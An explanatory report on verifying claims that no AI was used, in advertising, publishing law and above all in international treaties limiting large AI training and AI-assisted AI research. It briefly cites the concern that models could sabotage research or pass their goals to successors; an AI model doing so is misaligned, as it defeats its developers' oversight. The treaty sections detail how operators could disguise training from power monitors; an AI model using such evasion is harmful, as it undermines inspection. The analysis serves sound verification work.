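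Some staff fail to disclose AI use because they don't notice it. In *KI-Kennzeichnung für EPU und KMU*, the consultant Januschewsky (2026) describes a building firm in Salzburg that was convinced its website had no AI images. When they went through the site together, they found that three photographs of finished jobs had been altered. The firm's agency had replaced a grey sky and used generative AI to remove a site container. Nobody had thought of this as using AI. One consultant's anecdote can't show how common the problem is, but ordinary photo-editing software now includes these functions as standard.

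The firm was also typical in that a supplier had done the work. In *KI-Transparenz*, a presentation to Austrian organisations, Gorzala (2026) warns of "shadow content" that appears in scattered places across a company. If a manager says that the agency handles AI labelling, Gorzala asks whether the contract covers this. Schmoller-Schmidbauer (2026), in *Kennzeichnungspflicht bei KI*, found similar doubts among Austrian advertisers. The head of their trade association asked who would have to prove correct labelling in a chain from the client through agencies and production companies to influencers.

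### What an auditor could check at a newspaper

Nina Mohimi, head of strategy at the Austrian newspaper *Wiener Zeitung*, says in medianet's *Uns ist wichtig, neue Tools auszuprobieren* (2026) that the paper currently uses no AI-generated content in its advertising and marketing. This claim is narrow enough to test. The paper's journalists may use AI, but only with the chief editors' consent and through company accounts the paper has approved.

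An auditor would first have to define the claim's terms, including what dates "currently" covers and whether "AI-generated" includes a real photograph with a new sky. The Salzburg firm's case shows why the second question matters. Suppose the paper agrees that the claim covers every advertisement it published for itself in September and includes AI-altered pictures.

The auditor could then list everyone who worked on those advertisements and read their contracts. A useful contract would define and forbid AI-generated material, extend the ban to the supplier's own freelancers, and let the newspaper inspect working files. If an agency's contract doesn't mention AI, the newspaper has no basis for vouching for the agency's work.

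Next, if the approved AI accounts keep a history, the auditor can look for marketing staff who asked for slogans or pictures shortly before an advertisement appeared. Expense claims might reveal subscriptions that nobody approved. These checks cover only accounts that the company knows about or pays for, so they would miss a free chatbot on a personal phone.

Network logs can show that an office computer connected to a chatbot's website. They usually don't show what the person typed, and a journalist on the same network may have had permission to use the chatbot. They also miss AI functions inside a design program, because a connection to the software company's servers could be for an ordinary update. Searching the logs for individual employees would intrude on their privacy and yield fairly little evidence, so an auditor might reasonably wait until something else raised suspicion.

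Source files are much more useful for pictures. The auditor can ask for the original camera file and the layered working file, then compare them with the published version. A sky that is grey in the camera file and blue in the published version needs an explanation. The rarer the violations, the more pictures the auditor needs to check. If 3 of 60 pictures contain AI edits, checking 10 at random gives a 43% chance of finding at least one, and checking 30 gives an 88% chance. Checking all 60 would be feasible for a single month of advertising.

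Source files are almost useless for checking whether a person wrote a slogan. A six-word line has few if any drafts, and somebody who got it from a chatbot could type it in a few seconds. The auditor would have to rely on interviews, asking the copywriter, the designer and the account manager separately how each advertisement was made. People will probably be more open if the newspaper has promised not to punish those who admit a mistake during the audit.

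After all this, the auditor could say with some confidence that the pictures contained no AI edits and that the suppliers had accepted a ban, but not that the text was free of AI. A newspaper that wanted a defensible claim would do well to limit it to pictures.

### How the law deals with a false claim

A false "no AI" claim can break laws that are much older than chatbots. Under most of these laws, whether the claim is illegal depends on who made it, what evidence that person had, and who lost money, not on a laboratory test.

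In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive advertising and expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it. A publisher that advertised its books as free of AI without asking its authors could face FTC action even if the claim were true. The rule also applies to certifiers. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its AI detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text.

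A competitor can sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark law. It generally has to prove that the claim was false and that it hurt the competitor's sales or reputation. Showing that the seller has no evidence for the claim isn't enough. But once a case is under way, the court can order the seller to hand over emails, drafts and chatbot histories, and to answer questions under oath. A lawsuit can therefore uncover evidence of how a book was written that isn't in its text. Buyers can sue under state consumer laws, though few would do so alone over a $15 novel.

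European Union law is stricter with sellers who lack records, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lets a court or regulator require a company to prove a factual claim about its product and treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate. The directive also bans displaying a quality mark without authorisation. In Britain, advertisers must hold documentary evidence for objective claims before an advertisement runs. Since April 2025, the competition regulator has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

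These rules could give opposite results on the same facts. A publisher might have a clean detector score, no drafts and an author who insists she wrote every word. A competitor that sued in the US would probably lose, because it couldn't prove the no-AI claim false. A European regulator could ask the publisher to prove the claim true, and the publisher might fail. The European approach gives companies a much better reason to collect evidence while the work is under way, but it can penalise an honest publisher whose author writes in longhand and throws her notebooks away.

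Under US trademark law, the owner of a certification mark can lose its registration if it fails to control how people use the mark, so the Guild has a legal as well as a moral reason to pursue misuse. The owner also may not sell the kind of goods it certifies under the mark. The reasoning behind that rule counts against Press Gazette's claim to independence, whatever the legal status of its badge.

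Contract law applies between the parties to a contract. If an author warrants that her novel contains no AI text, and the publisher has to destroy 10,000 copies because it does, the publisher can show a definite loss. The Guild would find it harder to quantify the harm from one false mark, so Rasenberger's figure of hundreds of thousands of dollars may be more plausible as the total cost of a lawsuit than as damages. Liability also depends on the wording. A warranty about the text can make an author liable for her editor's use of AI, while a promise not to knowingly use AI would not.

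The EU's newer AI rules mostly concern disclosing AI use, not claiming its absence. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required publishers to disclose some AI-generated material, including text meant to inform the public about matters of public interest. The W3C AI Content Disclosure Community Group's *AI Content Disclosure for HTML* explains the main exception, which applies when a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. An AI-written news article can therefore lawfully carry no notice, and readers who take a missing label as a sign of human work will often be mistaken.

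EU rules on green marketing offer a model for stricter rules on human-made labels. The Austrian Markenartikelverband's *Greenwashing bekämpfen* (2026), a statement by makers of branded goods, concerns an EU directive that tightened the rules on environmental claims from 27 September 2026. Among other things, the directive bans sustainability labels backed by neither a certification scheme nor a public authority. A similar rule for human-made labels would get rid of the free badges. It would also threaten schemes that rely on signatures alone, unless they paid an independent party to monitor compliance.

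### What buyers pay for human work

People seem to value art more when they believe a person made it. Dibia cites an experiment with 565 viewers, and *Bias Against AI Art Can Enhance Perceptions of Human Creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six others with 2,965 people. In those six, participants rated art labelled as AI-made lower even when they said they couldn't distinguish it from human work. The label lowered the art's value even when a human collaborator was also credited.

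Experiments with labelled pictures don't establish a price premium for certified books. Participants spend no money, and the label is usually the only difference between two pictures, while a shopper choosing a thriller also cares about the author, the cover and the price. Friedman says no studies show a higher market value for books certified as human-authored, and she expects any value the label has to fade quickly. Her copyeditor, who reads a lot of fiction on Kindle Unlimited, disagreed and said she would "absolutely value" a reliable signal. In music, Zhu quotes research suggesting that artists who say plainly that real people wrote and sang their songs are gaining ground, but this isn't a measured price premium either.

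Even a reader who cares a lot should pay extra for a label only to the extent that it raises the chance that the book is human-written. Suppose she would pay $3 more for a book she knew was human-written than for one she knew wasn't. If 30% of unlabelled books and 10% of labelled ones contain AI writing, the label raises the chance of a human-written book from 70% to 90%. That increase is worth 20% of $3, or 60 cents. If cheating raises the share of labelled books that contain AI writing to 25%, the label is worth only 15 cents.

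Readers can't see what share of the labels are false, so they may keep paying the 60 cents long after the label has stopped being worth it. On 20,000 copies that comes to $12,000, which is a strong temptation for an author who thinks nobody will check. A successful label therefore needs more checking than an obscure one, and the Guild could spend part of any growth in its fees on random checks.

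## Treaty limits on large-scale AI computing

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them, and enough electricity for a small town. Inspectors can look for all of these, so a government's promise not to train such a model is more likely to be verifiable than any label saying a book was written without AI.

Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well on its data. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer questions. A treaty might forbid training above a certain size, or allow large-scale inference only with models that have passed safety tests. No such treaty exists, but researchers have written several drafts and begun testing ways to check compliance.

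### What a forbidden training run needs

Most proposals measure training by the total number of arithmetic operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a limit for training. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. At the lower speed, 10,000 H100s would take about a month to do 10²⁵ operations.

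Anyone violating the treaty would struggle to make such chips in secret. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Production depends on far fewer companies than tin smelting does. Inspectors can also count the chips after they leave the factory.

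### Declared and undeclared work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the American think tank RAND, sets out what inspectors would have to check. Operators first declare which large groups of AI chips they own and what each group has been used for. A cheat then has three main options. She can lie about a job, for example by declaring a weather simulation while training a model. She can describe her declared jobs truthfully but run an undeclared one in the chips' spare time. Or she can train the model in an undeclared data centre.

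Inspectors therefore need to establish that the operator has described the declared workloads accurately, that these workloads account for all use of known data centres, and that no hidden data centres exist. They also need to check whether the declared models and data obey the treaty, since an operator might honestly declare a job that breaks the rules and hope nobody notices.

A rational violator will choose the route least likely to be detected. If inspectors catch 95% of false declarations and 90% of undeclared jobs in known data centres, but only 20% of hidden data centres, the treaty's effective detection rate is about 20%.

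Baker and colleagues limit their framework to large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Checking smaller jobs would require inspecting a far larger number of ordinary computers and taking more precise measurements. Because of this limit, the framework can't support a claim that nobody in a country trained any AI.

### Six sources of evidence

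Baker and colleagues group the possible checks into six layers. In principle, each layer could cover every part of the problem, so a cheat who evaded one could still be caught by another.

| Layer | What it could see | What is unready or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The code and data each chip actually used | Current chips are probably too easy to hack, and inspectors may not trust the maker |
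| Network taps | Data passing between chips, or in and out of a cluster | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware, and nobody has fully solved how to analyse the data |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Measurements are imprecise, and they need trusted computers to re-run some of the work |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever the staff know | Usable soon, but a small, loyal team may stay silent |
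| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts of what the chips were doing | Usable soon, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, intercepted messages and secret plans | Already exists, but other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Chip features would give the most direct evidence, because a chip could sign a record of everything it ran. But the operator, who may be a government with excellent engineers, has physical access to the chip. Much weaker attackers have succeeded. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student with a laptop who broke an Intel security component in 2020, despite its high security certification. A flaw built into the hardware is often impossible to repair, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

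The three layers that depend on people need much less preparation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. Suppose each person involved in a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is about 95% with 300 people and 26% with 30. If the 30 are carefully chosen, they may also be less likely than average to talk. If AI did more of the engineering, fewer people would need to know about the project.

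### One check from start to finish

Suppose a company declares that a data centre spent March answering customers' questions with a model that the treaty permits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on every cable between the data centre's chips and the outside world. The device would compute a hash of each question and answer as it passes, the same kind of short code that protects a signed writing log. Inspectors would receive the hashes and note when they arrived, but couldn't read the customers' messages from them. The company would keep the full records.

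The company may worry that the device is sending the inspectors more than hashes. An optical splitter addresses this by dividing the light in the outgoing fibre, so the company gets a copy of everything the inspectors receive. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side built.

In April an inspector picks 3,200 of the hashes at random. The company must send the matching records to a trusted cluster, a small group of computers whose security both sides can confirm. The cluster computes the hashes again, and if the company has altered a record since March, its new hash won't match the original. The cluster then gives each question to the declared model and compares the new answer with the recorded one. If another model produced the recorded answer, the two will probably differ too much. The inspector can learn only whether each record passed.

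If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them, then

**chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

If 0.1% of the records are false and the cluster checks 3,200 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is about 96%, assuming that the cluster recognises every false record it is given. This chance does not depend on the total number of records, so a huge data centre needs no more samples than a small one.

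To check a declared training run, the cluster starts from a saved copy of the partly trained model, repeats the next stretch of training on the declared data, and compares the result with the operator's next saved copy. The two only have to be close, because AI chips sometimes give slightly different results for the same calculation. An operator could try to exploit that tolerance. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator might fabricate results that pass a partial repeat, and they want further tests to catch this.

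Even a perfect rerun checks only the work the operator declared. The device designed by Cankaya and colleagues would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out through the cables, but the operator could still train the model inside without any data crossing the boundary. Their design also relies on guards or cameras to stop data from leaving by another route.

Two companies are now testing parts of this system, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the system, has technical authority over Lucid's test plan and publishes the results, including the failures.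 This is much better than letting a company test its own product. Amodo gives no detection rates for either project. A rack also usually holds only a few dozen chips, while the largest data centres have hundreds of thousands.

### How much work a power meter can rule out

To catch a secret job inside a known data centre, inspectors need to compare the computing done with the computing declared, like the mass balance used for organic grain. A power meter on the supply cable seems the obvious tool because every operation uses energy and the operator can't falsify the meter's readings by changing the software on the chips.

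The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation varies with the type of number, where the chip stores the data, and the voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden work this uncertainty allows. Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up. Leaving aside cooling and idle power, which add some further slack,

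**most hidden work the meter can't rule out = h × (highest declared cost − lowest declared cost) / lowest hidden cost**

Suppose the declared work takes up half the machine's capacity and uses between 1.0 and 1.5 units of energy per operation, while hidden work uses at least 1.0. The inspector must allow for the possibility that the declared work used 1.5 units per operation. If it actually used 1.0, the operator could have used the remaining energy for hidden work equal to 0.5 × (1.5 − 1.0) / 1.0, or 25% of capacity. If the inspector can narrow the range for declared work to between 1.0 and 1.05, the figure falls to 2.5%. Hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, which sets a second limit.

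A power meter alone is close to useless for detecting hidden computing work. Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone from Nvidia A100 chips couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because chips work faster with less precise numbers. It is a cautious upper limit, but a deliberately deceptive schedule did hide work equal to at least 0.41 times the declared capacity.

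Re-running the declared work lowers the limit substantially, because the inspector then knows much more about the resources that work should have used. Under the strictest conditions, the limit fell to 0.059. If the same fraction applied to a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it would equal the capacity of 5,900 chips. At the speeds assumed above, those chips could do 10²⁵ operations in about seven weeks.

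### Recognising training from its power use

An inspector who can tell what kind of work a chip is doing may not need to count every operation. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the cables powering a single H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 25 non-AI workloads and 17 language models, each during inference and three kinds of training. A program trained on some of the models separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when they tested it on the others.

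Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded another 680 traces in which they disguised training as inference in four different ways. To imitate an inspector facing an unfamiliar trick, they trained a hardened detector on three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth. For three of the four held-out disguises, it caught training at least 99% of the time. For the other, it caught 48–88%, and an extra rule raised this to at least 98%. They designed that rule with this disguise in mind, so the lower figures are a better guide to how the detector would handle a new one. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

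Nvidia chips already report their power use, temperature and memory activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a detector that reads nine such measurements once a second without slowing the chip. This is cheaper than installing probes and works well when the operator is honest about the readings. But an operator who controls the software could fake the readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. An outside probe avoids this weakness, but inspectors must enter the building and protect the probe.

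Both detectors learned from examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead fitted a detector only to recordings of work that the operator had declared, in this case inference and idling, and had it flag anything that looked different. In a continuous test on one H200, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

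One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate. But if that rate held and each of 10,000 chips had its own monitor, inspectors would face about 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine the signals from many chips before investigating. An alarm in this system also means only that the work was undeclared, so the work might be a physics simulation that somebody forgot to list.

The recordings of declared work are the weak point. When Kimpson left idle periods out of them, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. These false alarms would be a nuisance, but inspectors would notice them at once. When he mixed some training into the recordings, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recordings being made. They could also occasionally run some training themselves to test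 the monitor, although a monitor that catches obvious training may still miss a subtler case.

### From one chip to a working data centre

Tests on a single chip are a poor guide to monitoring a data centre. The experiments on the H200 used probes that took hundreds of thousands or millions of readings a second. A meter on a whole building might take ten a second, and it measures the combined power of many chips running different jobs, after the building's electrical equipment has smoothed the signal.

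Scale also helps inspectors, because training a model on thousands of chips makes a building's power use rise and fall about once a second as the chips compute and then pause to exchange results. On a single A100, this variation is only about 0.4% of the chip's power, because the chip has no others to wait for.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this pulse even as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. Two readings a second were enough, so a fairly ordinary meter would do.

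They then tested eight ways of hiding the pulse, and only one worked well. Its most effective version escaped detection in 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the detector still caught 87% of the runs that used it, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. In a small training experiment, this version needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. A cheat would therefore need almost twice as many chips or almost twice as much time, and would still run a considerable risk of getting caught.

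These results are promising but rest on simulated data. The training part of the simulation draws on published measurements, while Kimpson and colleagues made up the inference part and haven't compared it with a real data centre. Other repetitive work can produce a similar pulse, including some kinds of permitted inference. Many operators also want to smooth their power use for the sake of the electricity grid, and equipment that does this could hide the pulse from a meter on the building's main supply. Inspectors would then have to place a meter closer to the chips. The team plans to measure a real cluster from outside while it trains a model, but doesn't yet have the hardware.

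### Looking for hidden data centres

None of these devices helps if the forbidden run takes place in a building that the inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding such buildings the part of verification most likely to fail as treaties extend to smaller training runs. The table combines their account of what a site looks like from outside with the time its chips would need to reach three of the proposed limits, again assuming H100s running at 40% of their top speed.

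| Chips | Power | What gives the site away | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling and electrical equipment | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on a fairly small building | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
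| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

By this measure, a limit of 10²⁷ looks enforceable, because a site that could reach it within a year would be hard to miss. Enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ looks much harder, because a violator could reach it in less than a year with a container of chips.

There is little evidence on how well satellites can detect data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but none of the data centres in the sample were deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

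Electricity records have similar limits. A 10-megawatt site stands out to the power company, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. A site with 100 chips uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of businesses that size.

Sales records may be more useful for finding AI chips than searching the landscape. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have governments collect several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors and let international inspectors check samples. It would also use satellite images and electricity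 data, which governments can share more readily than most intelligence.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also recommend tracking AI chips. Inspectors could start with existing methods by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. New chips would be tracked from the factory. The only untracked chips would be those hidden before the treaty began, and they would become outdated.

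Cheats could also spread a training run over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may therefore have to monitor clusters of only a few thousand chips, or even fewer. One remedy is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. They could still be used to answer customers' questions, which requires little data transfer, but they couldn't be efficiently combined with thousands of others for a large training run.

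Any fixed limit becomes less effective over time, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. A treaty that lowers its limit to keep up has to cover ever smaller sites. Baker and colleagues accept that no treaty could use such limits to prevent a given AI capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against capabilities that will later become cheap to develop.

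### What happened with nuclear weapons

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews three kinds of agreement. Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons require most countries to declare their nuclear material, which international inspectors measure. American and Soviet (later Russian) treaties limited each side's weapons, and the later ones let each side inspect the other's bases. For test bans, a network of 300 stations monitors for explosions and samples the air for particles.

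Baker found no known major failures in the strongest system of each kind. This is encouraging, but there were at most a few known attempts at serious violations, all of which the systems detected. If there were three, a system that caught only half of all violations would have had a one-in-eight chance of catching all of them. Any violation that nobody discovered would also be missing from the history.

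Inspectors under the older nuclear non-proliferation system concentrated on the facilities that countries had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspections. Governments then strengthened the system so that inspectors could follow up tips from intelligence agencies and visit suspicious sites more easily. An AI treaty that checked only declared data centres would repeat the original mistake.

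Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, and concludes that governments could begin with a limited scheme for AI if they gave inspectors the authority to expand it later. The comparison has limits because AI chips have far more civilian uses than enriched uranium does, and because governments have so far considered AI a less urgent danger than nuclear war, which makes them less willing to accept intrusive inspections.

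### Secrecy, cost and abuse

Companies and governments both have good reasons to keep foreign inspectors out. A company's trained models and methods may be worth billions of dollars, and a government may use the same chips for military work. The hashes and trusted clusters described above are meant to let inspectors verify a claim without seeing the underlying data. Baker adds that governments have disclosed very sensitive information before, such as when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

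That precedent applies better to a data centre's location than to its contents. Knowing where a missile is doesn't let anyone copy it, whereas a stolen AI model can be used immediately. A tap or sensor could also contain hidden spying equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published designs for these devices, scan them and take some apart. This would take years to organise, and for the first few years governments may prefer cruder checks such as counting chips and interviewing staff.

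The cost depends mostly on how precise the checks have to be. The most accurate checks would require making and installing millions of sensors or taps, one for almost every chip. Using one sensor per rack would be far cheaper but would leave more room for hidden work. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting AI data centres would cost about as much as governments already accept for nuclear inspections, or less. The estimate includes the inspections and the interruptions they cause, but not research or the replacement of insecure chips. It also assumes that the rules apply only to very large training runs in data centres, so it would be too low for a treaty that covered facilities as small as containers.

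A system that monitors every large data centre could be misused. Some proposals go beyond monitoring and call for chips that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed. Whoever issued the licences could shut down a rival's AI industry during a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also describe a milder version in which each country licenses its own chips while inspectors watch. The inspectors would learn how many chips were running but couldn't switch any off. A government that feared sabotage would have much less reason to refuse this version, although it would still have to trust the security of the chips.

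## Treaty limits that leave little trace: AI research and military decisions

An inspector looking for a secret training run can search for thousands of chips and the electricity they use. Some limits that governments and AI companies are now discussing cover much smaller acts, such as a researcher asking a new model why an experiment failed, or an officer approving a target because a program recommended it. Each takes a few seconds of computing on machines that people also use for permitted work.

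### Keeping new models out of AI research

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, which helps them build better models. Some employees fear that this could speed up development beyond anyone's ability to control it. In July 2026, more than a thousand of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes their request that the US government support an international effort on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter sets no limit that a company would have to prove it was following.

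About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed that companies be allowed to use a model in AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. With a nine-month wait, a company that finished models in January, May and September could start using them in research in October, February and June, respectively. It could sell each model to customers during the wait. The group argues that the rule would delay the point at which models can sabotage research or pass their own goals on to their successors.

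Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company wait a shorter time, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

| Proposal | What a company would have to prove | What the rule would still need to define |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nothing, because it only asks for tools | The limit itself |
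| AI Futures Project | No model that finished training in the past nine months conducted or assisted its AI research | "Assisted", and whether an update counts as new training |
| Amodei | A particular, much stronger model did not help build the next one during the wait | "Much stronger", and whether testing the model counts as help |

Amodei's version would be easier to check because it concerns one model for a fixed period. The company could keep an unreleased model on a few machines, let only safety testers use it, and log everything they did. Its claim would then be fairly close to a bounded negative. The nine-month rule is harder to check because it covers several models at once, and customers may already be using the newest. An engineer could open the public version on her phone, much as office workers use chatbots without telling their managers.

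A model's age can also be unclear. If a company retrains its January model in September on answers written by its newest model, the January model may gain many of the newer model's abilities. Unless the rule counts a model's age from its last such retraining, a company could comply while giving up little capability.

The AI Futures Project also suggests limits on how companies divide their computing. A company might have to use at least 70% of it to serve customers and 25% for published safety research. Auditors could check this by adding up hours of chip use, without judging what each conversation was about.

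Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how such an audit might work. The company logs every computing job, including the user, model, data and chip time. They argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat a basic version, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. In their example, research on making models more capable falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%. Even if the true figure were six points higher, at 26%, the rule would still have had a large effect.

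Dean and Larsen think similar logs could help verify a waiting period, but a 6% error would matter far more there. For a company with a million chips, that is 60,000 chips, which could run a great many copies of a forbidden model.

### Eight chips can be enough

A treaty could go further and forbid some AI research, whether people or machines do it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that would track chip sales, takes this approach. It restricts research as well as training because better methods would otherwise let developers build stronger models within the computing limit.

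Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how governments could check such a ban. In an earlier study of the new methods behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, around half of the methods had needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. The cut-off in total computing was about 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s could do in under four days at 40% of their top speed.

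Scher considers a cluster that small effectively undetectable. It might also be legal, because the draft treaty would require monitoring only for groups of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, which would cost about $500,000 by the draft's estimate. Someone could therefore legally buy eight for roughly $250,000, put them in an office and use them for research that the treaty prohibits.

A small experiment isn't always enough, however. Scher cites industry researchers who say many ideas work well in small tests but fail in large models, so a serious violator would eventually want a big cluster. The violator also needs people with rare skills. Scher thinks perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide could do frontier research, though estimates range from thousands to tens of millions, depending on who counts. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of tens of thousands, but that would stop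 helping if AI systems could do the research themselves, because anyone with a copy would need only chips.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Eight target covert projects, twelve monitor organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five check how declared chips are being used, and three try to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, could give other governments more confidence without collecting evidence.

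One mechanism would restrict chips to models on an approved list, which the chip would check before running a model. The list could include only models too weak to do forbidden research or, for the nine-month rule, only models that were old enough. This would work on machines a company reserves for research, but not on machines that also serve customers, because the same new model would be legal for a customer's tax question and illegal for an engineer's experiment. Scher also warns that the closest precedent, the software locks on films and music, has a poor record.

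Inspecting queries addresses the mixed case. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, would scan every question, answer and action and flag anything that looked like AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make this distinction "with some iteration". But if a company's staff sent a new model a million permitted requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, somebody would have to review 1,000 false alarms daily. A cheat could also disguise AI research, for example by presenting a model-training problem as pure mathematics.

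Query inspection should still work well for catching large-scale violations. If engineers made thousands of forbidden requests without disguising them, a classifier that caught only one in a hundred would probably flag several. It is difficult, however, to prove to an outsider that the classifier checked every request. Scher expects companies to find it fairly easy to add AI research to the uses they already screen for, but much harder to show inspectors that no model was running elsewhere.

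Resident inspectors would work full-time inside the company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An inspector at an AI company could attend research meetings, read code and ask why a team suddenly started working faster. Scher suggests having AI systems review the code as well and pass on only the findings relevant to the rules, so that the company's secrets stay private. Inspectors would then need assurance that the reviewing system had examined the right code and that nobody had tricked it.

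Signed statements would be much cheaper. Five or more employees from different divisions would periodically attest that the company was not doing forbidden research and had no plans to start. If each of five signatories independently had a 10% chance of knowing about a violation and refusing to sign, the chance of at least one refusal would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A dishonest company would choose people who knew nothing or would sign anything, and Scher accepts that the method would fail against a highly competent adversary. It would work better if inspectors chose the signatories.

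Rewards give employees a reason to come forward without being asked. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, people who report financial wrongdoing to the SEC can receive 10–30% of the penalties it collects. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. On the same terms, an employee who reported an AI company could receive $50–150 million of a $500 million government fine. Employees of a secret state project would need protection more than money, so Scher suggests offering asylum to them and their families.

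Scher rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the best ways to find covert projects, and automated review of code and queries as the best way to monitor declared companies. Checking large training runs for new methods is also promising. A violator who discovered a better method on eight hidden chips would want to use it on a large cluster, where inspectors could compare the training code with methods known before the ban. This wouldn't catch the small experiment, but it could keep the violator from gaining much from it.

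Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained improvements. This product test shares a weakness with AI text detectors. A surprisingly good model is a reason to investigate, but it could result from secret research, an undeclared training run or a lucky choice of data.

Scher warns that governments could use monitoring of researchers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. This risk is low for whistleblower channels and high for reading every query that a company's staff make.

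### What outsiders learned at Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It had to study the same activity that inspectors would under a ban, although no ban was in place and so METR had no negative claim to check.

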